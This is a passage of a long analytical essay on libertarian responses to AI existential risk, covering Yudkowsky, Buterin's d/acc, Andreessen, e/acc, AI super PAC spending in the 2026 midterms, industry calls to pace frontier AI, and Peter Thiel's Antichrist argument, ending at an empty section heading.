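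Yudkowsky rejects private violence for the same reason. Soon after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, he wrote that attacking one executive or laboratory would achieve nothing, because other companies would buy the chips and hire the staff. He argued that stopping 5 percent of AI research would not save 5 percent of humanity. Only a ban that applied everywhere would help, in his view, and only states can enforce one. A reader objected that states can be capricious too, and that Parliament was defending the law when it fought Charles I.

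Yudkowsky answers the charge of "worldwide tyranny" by pointing to nuclear weapons. In the 1940s and 1950s some people thought that only a world dictatorship could stop every country from getting the bomb, but treaties and inspections slowed its spread without one. He says that for nearly everyone, a rule against smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips to build a superintelligence would add very little to the list of forbidden things.

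The comparison does show that inspectors can control a rare material without spying on everybody. But nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and on Yudkowsky's view a single superintelligence would be enough to kill everyone, so his treaty would have to work much better than that one. It would also have to last for decades, even as better software reduced the number of chips a dangerous system needs. The limits on what researchers may study and publish would be especially hard for libertarians to accept. A libertarian who accepts Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger has good reason to support a halt, but should want it to be narrow and to have a way to end.

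### Buterin's defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin has tried to avoid both the race and the world authority. In November 2023 he estimated a roughly one-in-ten chance that AI would end humanity and proposed "d/acc", a play on "e/acc", the accelerationists' name for their movement. In January 2025 he expanded the name as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He wants to speed up technologies that make attack harder without giving anyone more power over others. His examples include better air filters and vaccines against pandemics, more secure software, and systems that help people check what they read.

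Buterin distrusts the plan to give the most powerful AI to one international body, because nobody has shown that such a body would stay trustworthy. He prefers a world in which people can protect themselves, much as mountains once protected the Swiss. This hope is very libertarian, and parts of it don't require governments to agree. In July 2025 he criticised the widely read forecast *AI 2027* because its AI gains almost unlimited power to attack while everyone else's defences barely improve.

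But he no longer relies on defence alone. In January 2025 he wrote that superintelligence might be six years away and that "we also have to slow down the bad". His first choice was to make the users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for harm. If that proved too weak, he would consider a "soft pause" that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Large AI chips would need weekly signatures from several international bodies to keep running. The signatures would work for all such chips or for none, so officials could not shut down only their opponents' chips.

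That last feature is an ingenious attempt to apply the libertarian ideal of one rule for everybody to an emergency power. It still requires chip makers everywhere to install the switch and powerful governments not to interfere with it. The defensive side of d/acc also depends on Hanson's kind of future, because air filters and secure software give people a good chance against an AI somewhat ahead of their own, but probably not against one far ahead of everybody.

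### Libertarians who reject limits

Other libertarians reject the premise. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, reviewed Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, for Reason. In *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Chilson (2026) argues that the book makes "an extraordinary claim" that requires extraordinary evidence, but offers only "a daisy chain" of thought experiments.

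Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, focuses more on the burden of proof. He has long defended "permissionless innovation", the principle that people may try new technologies by default and that anyone who wants to stop them must first show serious harm. He has also argued that schemes for global control of AI would be both unworkable and dangerous. His position reflects a reasonable worry that caution can also do harm. For example, delaying a good medicine can kill people just as releasing a bad one can, though the victims of the delay rarely know that the medicine could have helped them.

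Neither argument shows that libertarian principles forbid limits on AI no matter how great the danger. Chilson's argument depends on how likely the danger is, and strong evidence of danger would meet Thierer's burden of proof. The principle works well when society can observe a harm and then correct it, as it did with unsafe cars, but Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence would leave nobody to correct the harm. Two libertarians who agree about everything else could reach different conclusions about limits on AI if one thinks this claim has a 1 in 10 chance of being true and the other thinks the chance is 1 in 10 million.

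## Why did libertarian investors and AI safety advocates part ways?

Investors and safety advocates who later fell out over AI were still funding some of the same projects in 2014 and 2015. Elon Musk read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in the summer of 2014 and tweeted that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In January 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for safety research. Peter Thiel had spoken at the first Effective Altruism Summit in 2013, and both men backed OpenAI at its launch. The research they funded needed no action from Congress, but Musk had already told an audience at MIT in October 2014 that he was inclined to favour some regulatory oversight of AI, perhaps at the international level.

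Thiel had stopped giving to MIRI by then, and in January 2023 he told the Oxford Union how he had lost faith in it. According to the rough transcript in *Peter Thiel's second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023), he remembered the old Singularity Institute as "accelerationist" and utopian, with a little caution. When he reconnected with people from that world in 2015, they no longer seemed to be pushing AI as fast, and the project had become "some kind of escapist Burning Man camp". He said it had gone "from transhumanism to Luddite". To support this, he read out an April 2022 post in which Yudkowsky wrote that humanity would not learn to control AI in time and should try to die "with slightly more dignity".

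Thiel described his feelings eight years after the fact, but the date he gave matches the end of his donations. His description of the institute fits its founding in 2000 better than the years when he funded it. Yudkowsky had made safe design a condition of the whole project by 2001, four years before the two men met. His 2022 post is also weak evidence of Luddism, since he despaired about the research but did not ask anyone to stop building AI.

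*There's no libertarian approach to preventing the end of the world* (2023), an existential-risk researcher's reply to Thiel's speech, accepts the point Thiel disliked, that libertarian methods can't prevent catastrophe. By August 2024 the two sides were so far apart that *Thiel on AI & Racing with China*, a podcast transcript posted for LessWrong readers, reminded them that he had been an early funder of MIRI. A year later, according to Gizmodo, he named "someone like Greta or Eliezer" as a modern Antichrist.

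### Ten weeks in 2023

In the spring of 2023, people worried about AI began to demand action from governments. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute published its letter asking for a six-month pause, by government order if necessary. Musk signed it, as did Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks. Yudkowsky did not, and a week later he called for a much longer halt in an article in Time. In May, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. On 30 May, Altman, Geoffrey Hinton, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

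No laboratory paused, but in October President Biden ordered developers to report any model that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train and to share the results of their safety tests with the government.

Until 2023, libertarians who worried about AI never had to decide whether they feared it more than they feared regulators, because they could pay mathematicians to study safe AI without restricting anyone. A licensing requirement restricts every developer, including the start-ups in an investor's portfolio, and gives officials the power to refuse permission.

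### Andreessen's two essays

The investor Marc Andreessen, who had a great deal of money in software, was a new opponent of the safety advocates. He had never belonged to the circle around MIRI, so he did not break with them the way Thiel did. He had helped create the first widely used web browsers and later founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz with Ben Horowitz.

In *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023), Andreessen argued that intelligence has improved nearly everything people care about and that AI will supply more of it, for instance by giving every child a patient tutor. He called the fear that AI will decide to kill everyone a "category error". AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, he wrote, and it won't come alive any more than a toaster will. He argued that living things have goals because they evolved by competing to survive, and that machines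 did not evolve this way. He also complained that people who predict disaster offer no testable hypothesis.

Andreessen's comparison of AI to a toaster doesn't answer Yudkowsky and Bostrom, who never said the machine had to be alive. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser needs only a goal, and a chess program can pursue a win relentlessly without wanting anything in the human sense. Andreessen's complaint that the danger can't be tested is stronger, because nobody would survive a bad result in the experiment that matters most. But the same complaint applies equally to his own prediction that AI will save the world.

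Andreessen then gave two explanations for why clever people believe such things, and others have repeated them ever since. One was that AI risk had become a cult. He wrote that California has produced thousands of cults and that this one had the features of a millenarian apocalypse movement, including members who gave up ordinary life to prepare for the end. He accepted that its members could be sincere but did not think their beliefs should decide the law.

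Andreessen's other answer came from the economist Bruce Yandle, who in 1983 described the coalition behind laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported them because they could sell more illegal liquor when the stores were shut. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are the people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are the heads of large AI companies, who would welcome licensing because it would protect them from start-ups and open-source software. He thought the bootleggers usually win, and gave the example of the banking reforms after the 2008 crash, which were supposed to deal with banks that were too big to fail but left the biggest ones bigger.

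This is a good reason to read any proposed licensing law closely, but it doesn't tell us whether the danger is real. Liquor did ruin people's lives, regardless of who profited from Sunday closing laws. Venture capitalists' motives are also open to suspicion, because they make money when young companies grow without restriction.

Andreessen proposed letting companies of every size build as fast as they could, with no protection for the large ones and no limits on openly shared models. He also wanted the government to work with industry on defence so that America and its allies would beat China, which Max More and the other Extropians would have found hard to accept.

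*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023) was more a creed than an argument, with dozens of lines that begin "We believe". Andreessen cited Hayek against central planning and listed "existential risk", "sustainability" and "tech ethics" among the slogans of a campaign against progress. His "patron saints" included Ray Kurzweil, Nick Land and David Friedman. Like More's early creed, the manifesto combined support for free markets with hope for greater intelligence, and it likewise left dangerous experiments unregulated.

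Its most serious claim was that slowing AI causes deaths, and that a death AI could have prevented is "a form of murder". About 60 million people die each year, out of some 8 billion. Suppose that superhuman AI would end all death on the day it arrived, which is the most favorable assumption for Andreessen. If it arrived a year later, 60 million more people would die, or 0.75 percent of everyone alive. The delay would still save more lives than it lost if the extra year of work reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in ten should therefore be willing to wait if the time would be well used, though at one in a million they should hurry. Whether the murder claim holds depends on the size of the risk, which Andreessen had dismissed without estimating it.

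### The accelerationists

Two other names on his list of saints were @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, pseudonymous Twitter accounts whose owners had helped start "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, in 2022. The name makes fun of effective altruism. Accelerationists want people to develop AI as fast as possible and oppose most limits on it. In December 2023 Forbes revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Verdon had founded a chip company, Extropic, whose name recalls the Extropians.

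The movement's founding texts start from thermodynamics. Some physicists have suggested that matter driven by a source of energy tends to arrange itself to absorb and release more of it, and that life is one result. Verdon and his friends extended this idea to civilisation. They argued that markets and technology find ever better ways of capturing energy, so capitalism is a kind of intelligence, and trying to control it centrally will only make it worse. They expected this process to spread intelligence to the stars, and said they had no particular loyalty to biological life as its carrier.

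Max More made the Hayekian part of this argument in 1991. The physics adds little, because a tendency in nature isn't a reason to help it along. Cancers, for example, also capture energy efficiently, but we have no reason to help them grow. If the process doesn't need human beings, people who want to survive have grounds to resist it, much as Brian Atkins would have had grounds to stop funding the young Yudkowsky.

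Many people who put "e/acc" in their profiles probably never read the physics behind it. To them it meant optimism and impatience with a country that takes a decade to approve a power line. Vitalik Buterin addressed his d/acc proposal to people like that, publishing it a month after Andreessen's manifesto. He agreed with Andreessen about the benefits of technology in general but thought AI was a special case.

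### Into government

Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Donald Trump in July 2024. Andreessen later gave AI as one reason, saying that Biden administration officials had told them not to fund AI start-ups because the government intended to deal with only a few large companies.

The journalist Jacob Silverman thinks the turn began earlier. In *Gilded Rage*, a conversation with the economist Paul Krugman recorded in October 2025, he described investors who felt unappreciated by the press and oppressed by progressive politics during the pandemic. David Sacks, who had worked with Thiel and Musk at PayPal, was already campaigning to remove San Francisco's district attorney in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed. That is fairly strong evidence that AI rules did not start the movement to the right, though they may well have brought in investors who joined later. Silverman also connected the turn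 to the older projects of exit, saying that some of the people who had failed to escape ordinary politics decided to take over the government instead.

Trump revoked Biden's order on the day he returned to office and made Sacks his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance, a protégé of Thiel's, told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. But not all Republicans agreed. When the industry's allies in Congress tried to bar states for ten years from enforcing their own AI laws, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure.

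### The price of the midterms

The two sides next competed to influence who would sit in Congress. In August 2025, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. A rival network, Public First, followed some months later. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reported that AI companies and a few rich individuals had given more than $180 million to such groups and related non-profits.

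The aims and donors below come from Sataua's *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (2026) and Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). The spending figures come from PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers*, which totals federal filings through 11 November 2026.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and a single national standard | Stronger safeguards |
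| Known donors | Andreessen and Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25 million | Dario Amodei, $1 million; Anthropic gave millions to a related non-profit on condition that none went to elections |
| Spent for or against candidates | $36.0 million | $26.8 million |
| Spent on Alex Bores | $8.2 million against | $15.0 million for |

A wider count that Sataua cites reaches $79 million across 68 seats, partly because it includes other groups, such as one that promotes data centres.

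Bores, a member of New York's state assembly and a co-author of the state's AI safety law, lost the Democratic primary for a seat in Manhattan in June. His defeat was not a clear victory for Leading the Future, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan (2026) noted in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Both networks became more cautious after that race. Shortly before the election, Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

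PaidForPolitics reports that in decided races, 69 percent of the money from the lighter-regulation side and 77 percent from the stronger-regulation side backed the winner. Neither figure is impressive, because so many of the seats were safe. In South Carolina, Leading the Future's Republican arm and the data-centre group spent $4.8 million on the Senate candidate Darline Graham. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points. It was a bad year for Republicans, and most of those whom either network supported in close races lost. On the same night, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

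Very little of this money went into arguing for liberty. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one advertisement that praised a Democrat in Utah because he "fought back against MAGA" and another that praised a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future's two arms supported both men. The group's main goal, a federal rule that overrides state laws, is also strange for libertarians, who have usually liked competition between jurisdictions. They could answer that a strict law in California or New York governs software everywhere, leaving other states no real choice.

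The list of donors gives mixed support to Andreessen's theory about bootleggers. Anthropic fits the theory because it is a large laboratory that funds groups seeking more regulation. OpenAI does not fit, because its president became one of the largest donors to the campaign for light rules. Altman had been the obvious bootlegger in 2023, when he asked the Senate to require licences.

### Pacing the frontier

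By the summer of 2026, the strongest calls for a way to slow AI were coming from inside the companies. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 28 July more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published a letter asking the US government for the means to slow down. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) later listed 1,171 names, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI's president, meanwhile, paid to keep regulation light.

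The signatories asked Washington to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", a narrower request than the pause sought in 2023. Their companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress so much that no one could understand the results. No company or country could slow down alone because each was under too much pressure to keep going. Vernor Vinge had thought nothing could relieve such pressure, but the signatories thought governments might if they had reliable ways to check on one another.

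Some of them still hoped to begin without the state. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had moved to Thinking Machines, wrote that he would like laboratories to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, even before the government became involved.

Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk supported him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed legislation that would require frontier laboratories to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators to their offices. The government would be able to block dangerous training runs. A company that developed a much stronger model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause.

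Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). This is the bootlegger argument again, and Sacks had made the same charge against Anthropic in October 2025. The charge has some merit, because a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford evaluators more easily than a newcomer can, and the officials who write the tests will probably learn the subject from the companies they test. But rules that apply only to the most powerful models would leave most start-ups alone, and the waiting period would hold back the leading companies, which in November included Anthropic. Whether the law would protect large companies depends mostly on where Congress set the threshold and whether that threshold rose as computing became cheaper.

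The Trump administration preferred voluntary commitments, and on 29 September 2026 companies signed a set of them called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. A strict libertarian could accept little more than a voluntary agreement. But a company that falls behind can stop complying without breaking the law, a weakness Vinge would have expected. Still, the administration had begun by cancelling a reporting requirement, and less than two years later it was asking for outside audits.

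### Alarm beyond Silicon Valley

The public had moved further than the White House. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), the polling centre AP-NORC found that 64 percent of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8 percent thought AI was developing too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll from September, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Concern that widespread cannot be confined to a small group of libertarians. However, people who say they are concerned when a pollster asks may not think about the subject often, and the ballot measures suggest that many of them worry more about data centres near their homes.

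Politicians who do not support small government have also taken up the subject. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham of the Labour Party, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that machines might soon improve themselves without human direction. The same month Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's journal of theory, published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival, an argument Yudkowsky had been making to a few hundred readers twenty years earlier.

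### Musk on both sides

Musk fits neither camp. He spent more than $250 million on the 2024 election, mostly to help Trump, and then ran an office that cut federal agencies and dismissed their staff. He wants fewer rules on most subjects, but he told America's governors in 2017 that AI was a rare case in which regulators should act before harm occurs. In August 2024 he supported a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models test them for catastrophic risks. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI opposed it, and the governor vetoed it.

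Musk has also been building the technology he warns about. He registered his company xAI in March 2023, the month he signed the letter asking laboratories to pause, and critics said he only wanted time to catch up. That may have been part of his motive, since a six-month pause would not have set back a company with no model. But it does not explain his support for the California bill, which would have applied to xAI as well, or his warnings at MIT in 2014, when he had no AI laboratory of his own.

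## Why does Peter Thiel connect AI safety with the Antichrist?

Peter Thiel fears that people who are frightened of technology will agree to a world government that nobody can leave or restrain. He calls it the one-world state and identifies it with the Antichrist, a deceiver in Christian tradition who imitates Christ and rules the world shortly before it ends. Thiel thinks people who want governments to stop AI are helping to create such a state, whether or not they mean to. He built the argument over nearly twenty years, and for most of that time it had little to do with AI.

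### Girard, Schmitt and the essay of 2007

Thiel became friends with René Girard, a Christian thinker and scholar of French literature at Stanford. Girard held that people mostly learn what to want by copying one another. People who want the same things become rivals, and the rivalry can spread until a whole community is close to violence. According to Girard, ancient societies made peace by blaming one victim and killing or expelling that person. The Gospels undermined this practice by showing that the victim was innocent. That was a moral advance, but it left people without their old way of stopping such violence, and in 1945 they acquired nuclear weapons.

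Girard read the biblical prophecies of the end of the world as a forecast of what people would do to one another, not as a threat from God. In *Apocalypse Now*, the first half of an October 2024 Hoover Institution interview, Thiel recalled that Girard called them "just a scientific prediction" about what humanity would do with ever more powerful technology. On this reading, people might be able to prevent the apocalypse, as they might the disasters that Nick Bostrom studies.

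Girard's theory does not address regulators or taxes. In Salmagundi's *From Philosophy to Power*, a former student of Girard's argues that critics have not shown that the theory caused Thiel's right-wing politics. Thiel's fear of a world state owes more to Carl Schmitt, a German legal scholar who joined the Nazi Party, than to Girard. In *The Real Stakes, and Real Story, of Peter Thiel's Antichrist Obsession*, Bullard traces Thiel's interest in Schmitt to a conversation about thirty years ago with the Austrian theologian Wolfgang Palaver.

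Thiel discussed both thinkers in *The Straussian Moment* (2007), his response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. He argued that the modern West had kept the peace by treating questions about God and human nature as private and concentrating on business. Osama bin Laden, a rich man who wanted a holy war, did not fit that arrangement. Schmitt had held that politics always divides people into friends and enemies, so no state could unite all of humanity. But people everywhere might give up politics altogether for comfort and entertainment. Schmitt thought only the Antichrist could bring this about, by promising "peace and security".

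The essay's practical advice is nearly the opposite of Thiel's later view. He wrote that the new threat required "more security at the expense of less freedom" and dismissed the American Civil Liberties Union's defence of individual rights as an anachronism. For a lasting American peace, he looked to Echelon, a secret system of cooperation among intelligence services, rather than to the United Nations. In 2025 he complained about the financial surveillance that followed the Patriot Act, which Congress passed a few weeks after the attacks, and counted such surveillance as part of an "Antichrist-like system". Although Thiel may have changed his mind in the intervening eighteen years, the earlier essay is decent evidence for his later argument, because it shows that fear can lead even an intelligent man who dislikes government to accept global surveillance.

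### Why an investor can ignore the end of the world

Thiel's next essay on the subject, "The Optimistic Thought Experiment", came out in 2008 in a journal of the Hoover Institution, a conservative think tank at Stanford. Casnocha (2008), in *Peter Thiel's Optimistic Thought Experiment*, reported reading the 10,000-word essay twice without understanding all of it, but the central idea is simple. Suppose that this century either trade and technology will flourish or a catastrophe will destroy the markets along with everything else. An investor with $60 can keep the money or buy a share that will be worth $100 if things go well.

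| | Things go well | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cash | $60 | Worthless |
| Buy the share | $100 | Worthless |

Buying the share is better than holding cash whether the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent or 90 percent. Investors who think only about the good future may therefore be acting reasonably, and a high share price does not show that the world is safe. Thiel applied the same reasoning to AI at the 2007 Singularity Summit. According to Axios' *How to invest in the singularity* (2017), he said the only real choice was to bet on the singularity succeeding.

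The example leaves out the option of spending the money. If catastrophe had a 90 percent chance, most people would rather enjoy $60 now than take a 10 percent chance of $100 later. The example also assumes that the catastrophe leaves nothing behind, whereas gold or farmland might be very valuable after a war with survivors. And legislatures and AI laboratories, unlike ordinary investors, can change the odds. As Theopolis Institute's *Global Boom and Bust* (2018) points out, Thiel thought it dangerous that investors and politicians ignored the possibility of apocalypse. His reasoning explains how someone can expect disaster and still buy technology shares, but it doesn't justify ignoring the danger.

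Thiel also wrote in the essay that globalisation could end in worldwide anarchy or worldwide tyranny, and that the best future follows a "straight and narrow path" between them, an image he still uses. Foresight Institute's *Peter Thiel on technology and globalization* reprinted the passage.

A year later, in *The Education of a Libertarian* (Cato Unbound, 2009), he described "a deadly race between politics and technology". He thought no truly free places were left, so libertarians needed technology to create some beyond the reach of governments. He warned them not to assume that technology would win by itself, and wrote that everything might depend on "a single person" who built the right machinery. AI was not among the technologies he recommended, although he had been giving money to the Singularity Institute for more than three years. But if technology is how people escape politics, anyone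 who asks governments to restrain it is obstructing that escape.

### The argument of 2024

By the time Peter Robinson interviewed him for the Hoover Institution on 8 October 2024, Thiel had a complete argument. He began by admitting that nuclear war, engineered diseases, environmental damage and AI-controlled weapons are real dangers. He thought the effective altruists were "winning the argument" about AI in Silicon Valley, but he disagreed with them about superintelligence. He dismissed the idea of a godlike machine as "futuristic transhumanist nonsense" and compared AI's importance with that of the internet in the late 1990s. He was thinking more of military drones, which armies have reason to make autonomous because an enemy can jam the link to a human operator.

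If AI is about as important as the internet, as Thiel estimates, a worldwide ban would give up a lot of freedom to prevent a limited danger. That loss would seem small if a superintelligence would otherwise kill everyone. Much of Thiel's disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, like Robin Hanson's, is therefore about how powerful and dangerous AI will become.

Thiel also said that one could criticise people who study catastrophes for "not being apocalyptic enough", because each group tends to worry about a single danger. He would put them all in a room to argue about priorities and add a totalitarian world government to their list, since nobody could reverse it. This concern already falls within the field he criticises, as the usual definition of existential risk covers such a government and Bryan Caplan estimated its probability in 2008.

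Thiel turned to fiction to explain why anyone would agree to such a government. The Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov published a short tale about the Antichrist in 1900, and the English priest Robert Hugh Benson published the novel *Lord of the World* soon after. In both, a charming humanitarian takes over the world, but neither author explains convincingly how. Thiel calls this a "plot hole" and uses the atomic bomb to fill it. He argues that since 1945, an ambitious ruler could win power by "talking about Armageddon all the time" and offering people peace and safety.

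There is good evidence that governments grow when people are afraid. The historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that governments take on new powers in emergencies and keep some of them afterwards. But the evidence that fear leads to a world government is much weaker. Thiel and Robinson discussed *One World or None*, a 1946 American film that demanded international control of atomic energy as the only alternative to death. People were terrified of the bomb and famous physicists wanted a world government, but the Cold War prevented one. Rivalry between America and China could prevent one today. Fear of AI is widespread in America too, but the White House has so far asked companies only for voluntary commitments.

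Thiel then considered what it would take to stop AI. He had in mind the policing described in Bostrom's paper on the vulnerable world. Thiel argued that if anybody with a computer might program a dangerous AI, the authorities would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere", and that an organisation able to do this could control the whole world.

Someone who dislikes California's taxes can move to Texas, but nobody could emigrate from a world state, and no rival country could put pressure on it. Thiel compared it to "East Germany with no escape". This is the libertarian case for exit, and it is strong because competition from neighbours is one of the few restraints on a government that controls its own courts and police. Thiel also thinks the Bible teaches that crowds are mad, and a world state would contain the largest crowd possible.

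Finally, he argued that newspapers discuss Armageddon freely, whereas people who mention the Antichrist get strange looks. He concluded that we should worry about both but be "way more worried" about the Antichrist, "because no one's worried about it".

Thiel doubts that a one-world state would keep people safe. As he reads the Bible, the Antichrist comes before Armageddon, so humanity might submit to a global government and then find that "the AI still goes mad". He also thinks that without economic growth, people fight bitterly over a fixed amount of wealth and society drifts towards dictatorship.

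Thiel believes that progress outside computing has been slow since about 1970, partly because people became afraid of what science could do. But he conceded that if progress had continued at the speed people once expected, the world "might have self-destructed" by now. This weakens his case, because it means that fear of technology may have saved humanity without a world state.

### The force that holds the Antichrist back

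Christians who expected the Antichrist also wondered what was delaying him. In his second letter to the Thessalonians, Paul mentions a *katechon*, Greek for "that which holds back", something or someone that restrains lawlessness until the time comes. He does not explain what it is. Some early Christians thought it was the Roman Empire. Schmitt extended the role to the medieval German emperors and eventually the Third Reich, according to Genealogies of Modernity's *On Not Counting on the Katechon, Part I*.

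Thiel gives milder examples of a katechon, including the good aspects of the Roman Empire, the Austrian statesman Metternich's attempt to preserve order in Europe after Napoleon, and Western anti-communism from 1949 to 1989. He thinks a katechon can work for a time but not for ever. In the second half of the Hoover interview, he called the United States a natural candidate for both katechon and Antichrist, because it leads the resistance to a world state and is also best placed to run one.

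That is a fair view of American power, but it makes the idea hard to apply. If Congress forced AI laboratories to slow down, the law might count as a katechon, since Thiel agrees that runaway technology is pushing the world towards Armageddon. But it might equally count as help for the Antichrist if other countries copied it and nobody could escape the rules. The concept doesn't distinguish between these cases, so people who use it have to decide on other grounds.

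### From San Francisco to Rome

In September 2025, Thiel gave four private lectures in San Francisco for the ACTS 17 Collective, a Christian group concerned with technology. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* quotes him as saying the Antichrist of this century is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He called Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who "argue for world government to stop science".

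Neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom wants to stop all science, and both have favoured research on human enhancement. Thiel is closer to the truth about world government, which Bostrom has discussed as a remedy. Yudkowsky came closest to proposing a one-world state with "coherent extrapolated volition", his plan for a superintelligence when Thiel was funding the Singularity Institute. It would have left people with nowhere to escape to. The treaty between governments that Yudkowsky now wants is less like a one-world state than that plan was.

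Thiel spent a good part of the lectures on money. He listed "tax treaties, financial surveillance, and sanctions architecture" as features of the Antichrist's system, and complained that "it's become quite difficult to hide one's money". He connected this to a passage in Revelation where nobody can buy or sell without the mark of the beast.

Reason found the lectures surprisingly libertarian and approved of Thiel's refusal to prescribe a formula for resisting the Antichrist, but it also had reservations. Thiel mocked "lame libertarian abstractions" and praised the CIA of the 1960s through the 1980s as a "rogue thing" outside the State Department. A libertarian who fears unchecked power would normally cite a rogue intelligence agency as an example of it.

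Thiel has also made the argument in two essays written with Sam Wolfe for *First Things*, a conservative religious magazine. *Voyages to the End of the World* (2025) treats four works of fiction as a debate about whether science will summon the Antichrist or suppress him. In Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis*, a secretive college of scientists has almost complete power over nature, and Thiel and Wolfe argue that one of the islanders is the Antichrist in disguise. They read Jonathan Swift's *Gulliver's Travels* as a Christian attack on Bacon. In Alan Moore's comic *Watchmen*, a billionaire fakes an alien invasion that kills millions in New York, and the frightened superpowers form a world government. In Eiichiro Oda's manga *One Piece*, a world government has ruled for eight centuries and suppresses a lost technology that resembles our own.

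*Watchmen* illustrates Thiel's idea about fear well. But Bacon's Antichrist rules through science, while Oda's suppresses it. If the Antichrist might do either, a company that used AI to dominate the world would fit the description as well as a regulator who banned AI. The essay mentions AI only in passing.

Thiel told Robinson that the slogan "One world or none?" makes world government sound like the only sane choice, because the alternative is no world at all. "Antichrist or Armageddon?" offers two bad options, which encourages people to look for another. Thiel is right that the 1946 slogan, "One world or none?", posed a false choice, but most people who worry about AI have rejected it too. They propose liability, outside testing and limits on large data centres, which fall well short of a world government.

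In March 2026 Thiel lectured on the Antichrist in Rome. In *The Pope and the Antichrist* (First Things, 2026), he writes that he expected the Church to ignore him, but he found photographers outside the supposedly secret venue, and a priest who had not attended publicly wondered whether Thiel should burn for heresy. The essay argues that Pope Benedict XVI believed he was living in the end times but only hinted at this until he was very old. It also claims that Benedict suspected Hans Küng, a liberal theologian who wanted the world's religions to agree on a common ethic for the sake of peace.

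AI appears only once in this second essay, in a list of dangers that young people "understand and fear", along with climate change, demographic collapse and nuclear weapons. Thiel and Wolfe do not mention regulators or legionnaires, though press coverage could easily suggest that they do. In the Fortune article *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, Lichtenberg (2026) says the essay portrays a leader who builds "harmonized regulatory regimes", and the headline calls the Antichrist "a tech and climate regulator". He also puts the legionnaires at the centre of Thiel's framework, but Thiel used that word in San Francisco, not in the essay. Thiel and Wolfe warn about such accusations that "everybody who thinks about the Antichrist for long enough identifies a specific candidate", and they praise Benedict for resisting that temptation.

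### Does neglect make a danger greater?

Neglect can justify giving the one-world state more attention, but it doesn't justify Thiel's claim that people should fear it more than Armageddon. Suppose that one disaster has a 5 percent chance of happening and ten thousand people are working to prevent it, while an equally bad disaster has a 1 percent chance and nobody is working on it. The next volunteer might do more good by working on the neglected disaster, because nobody has taken even the easy precautions. Effective altruists often argue this way. But the neglected disaster is still only a fifth as likely, so a society that had to accept one of the two risks should accept that one.

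Thiel's better explanation is that people overlook the danger of a one-world state because they see it as the solution to their other fears. This would explain the blind spot, if people do have one. But Farrow, in *Corrupting the Katechon*, calls Thiel's statement that nobody else is talking about the Antichrist "odd (and untrue)". The fear of world government is also widely familiar, even if the word "Antichrist" may sound strange at Stanford. The *Left Behind* novels, in which the Antichrist becomes head of the United Nations, have sold tens of millions of copies, and American politicians have campaigned against the United Nations on secular grounds for decades.

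### Is a treaty on AI a world state?

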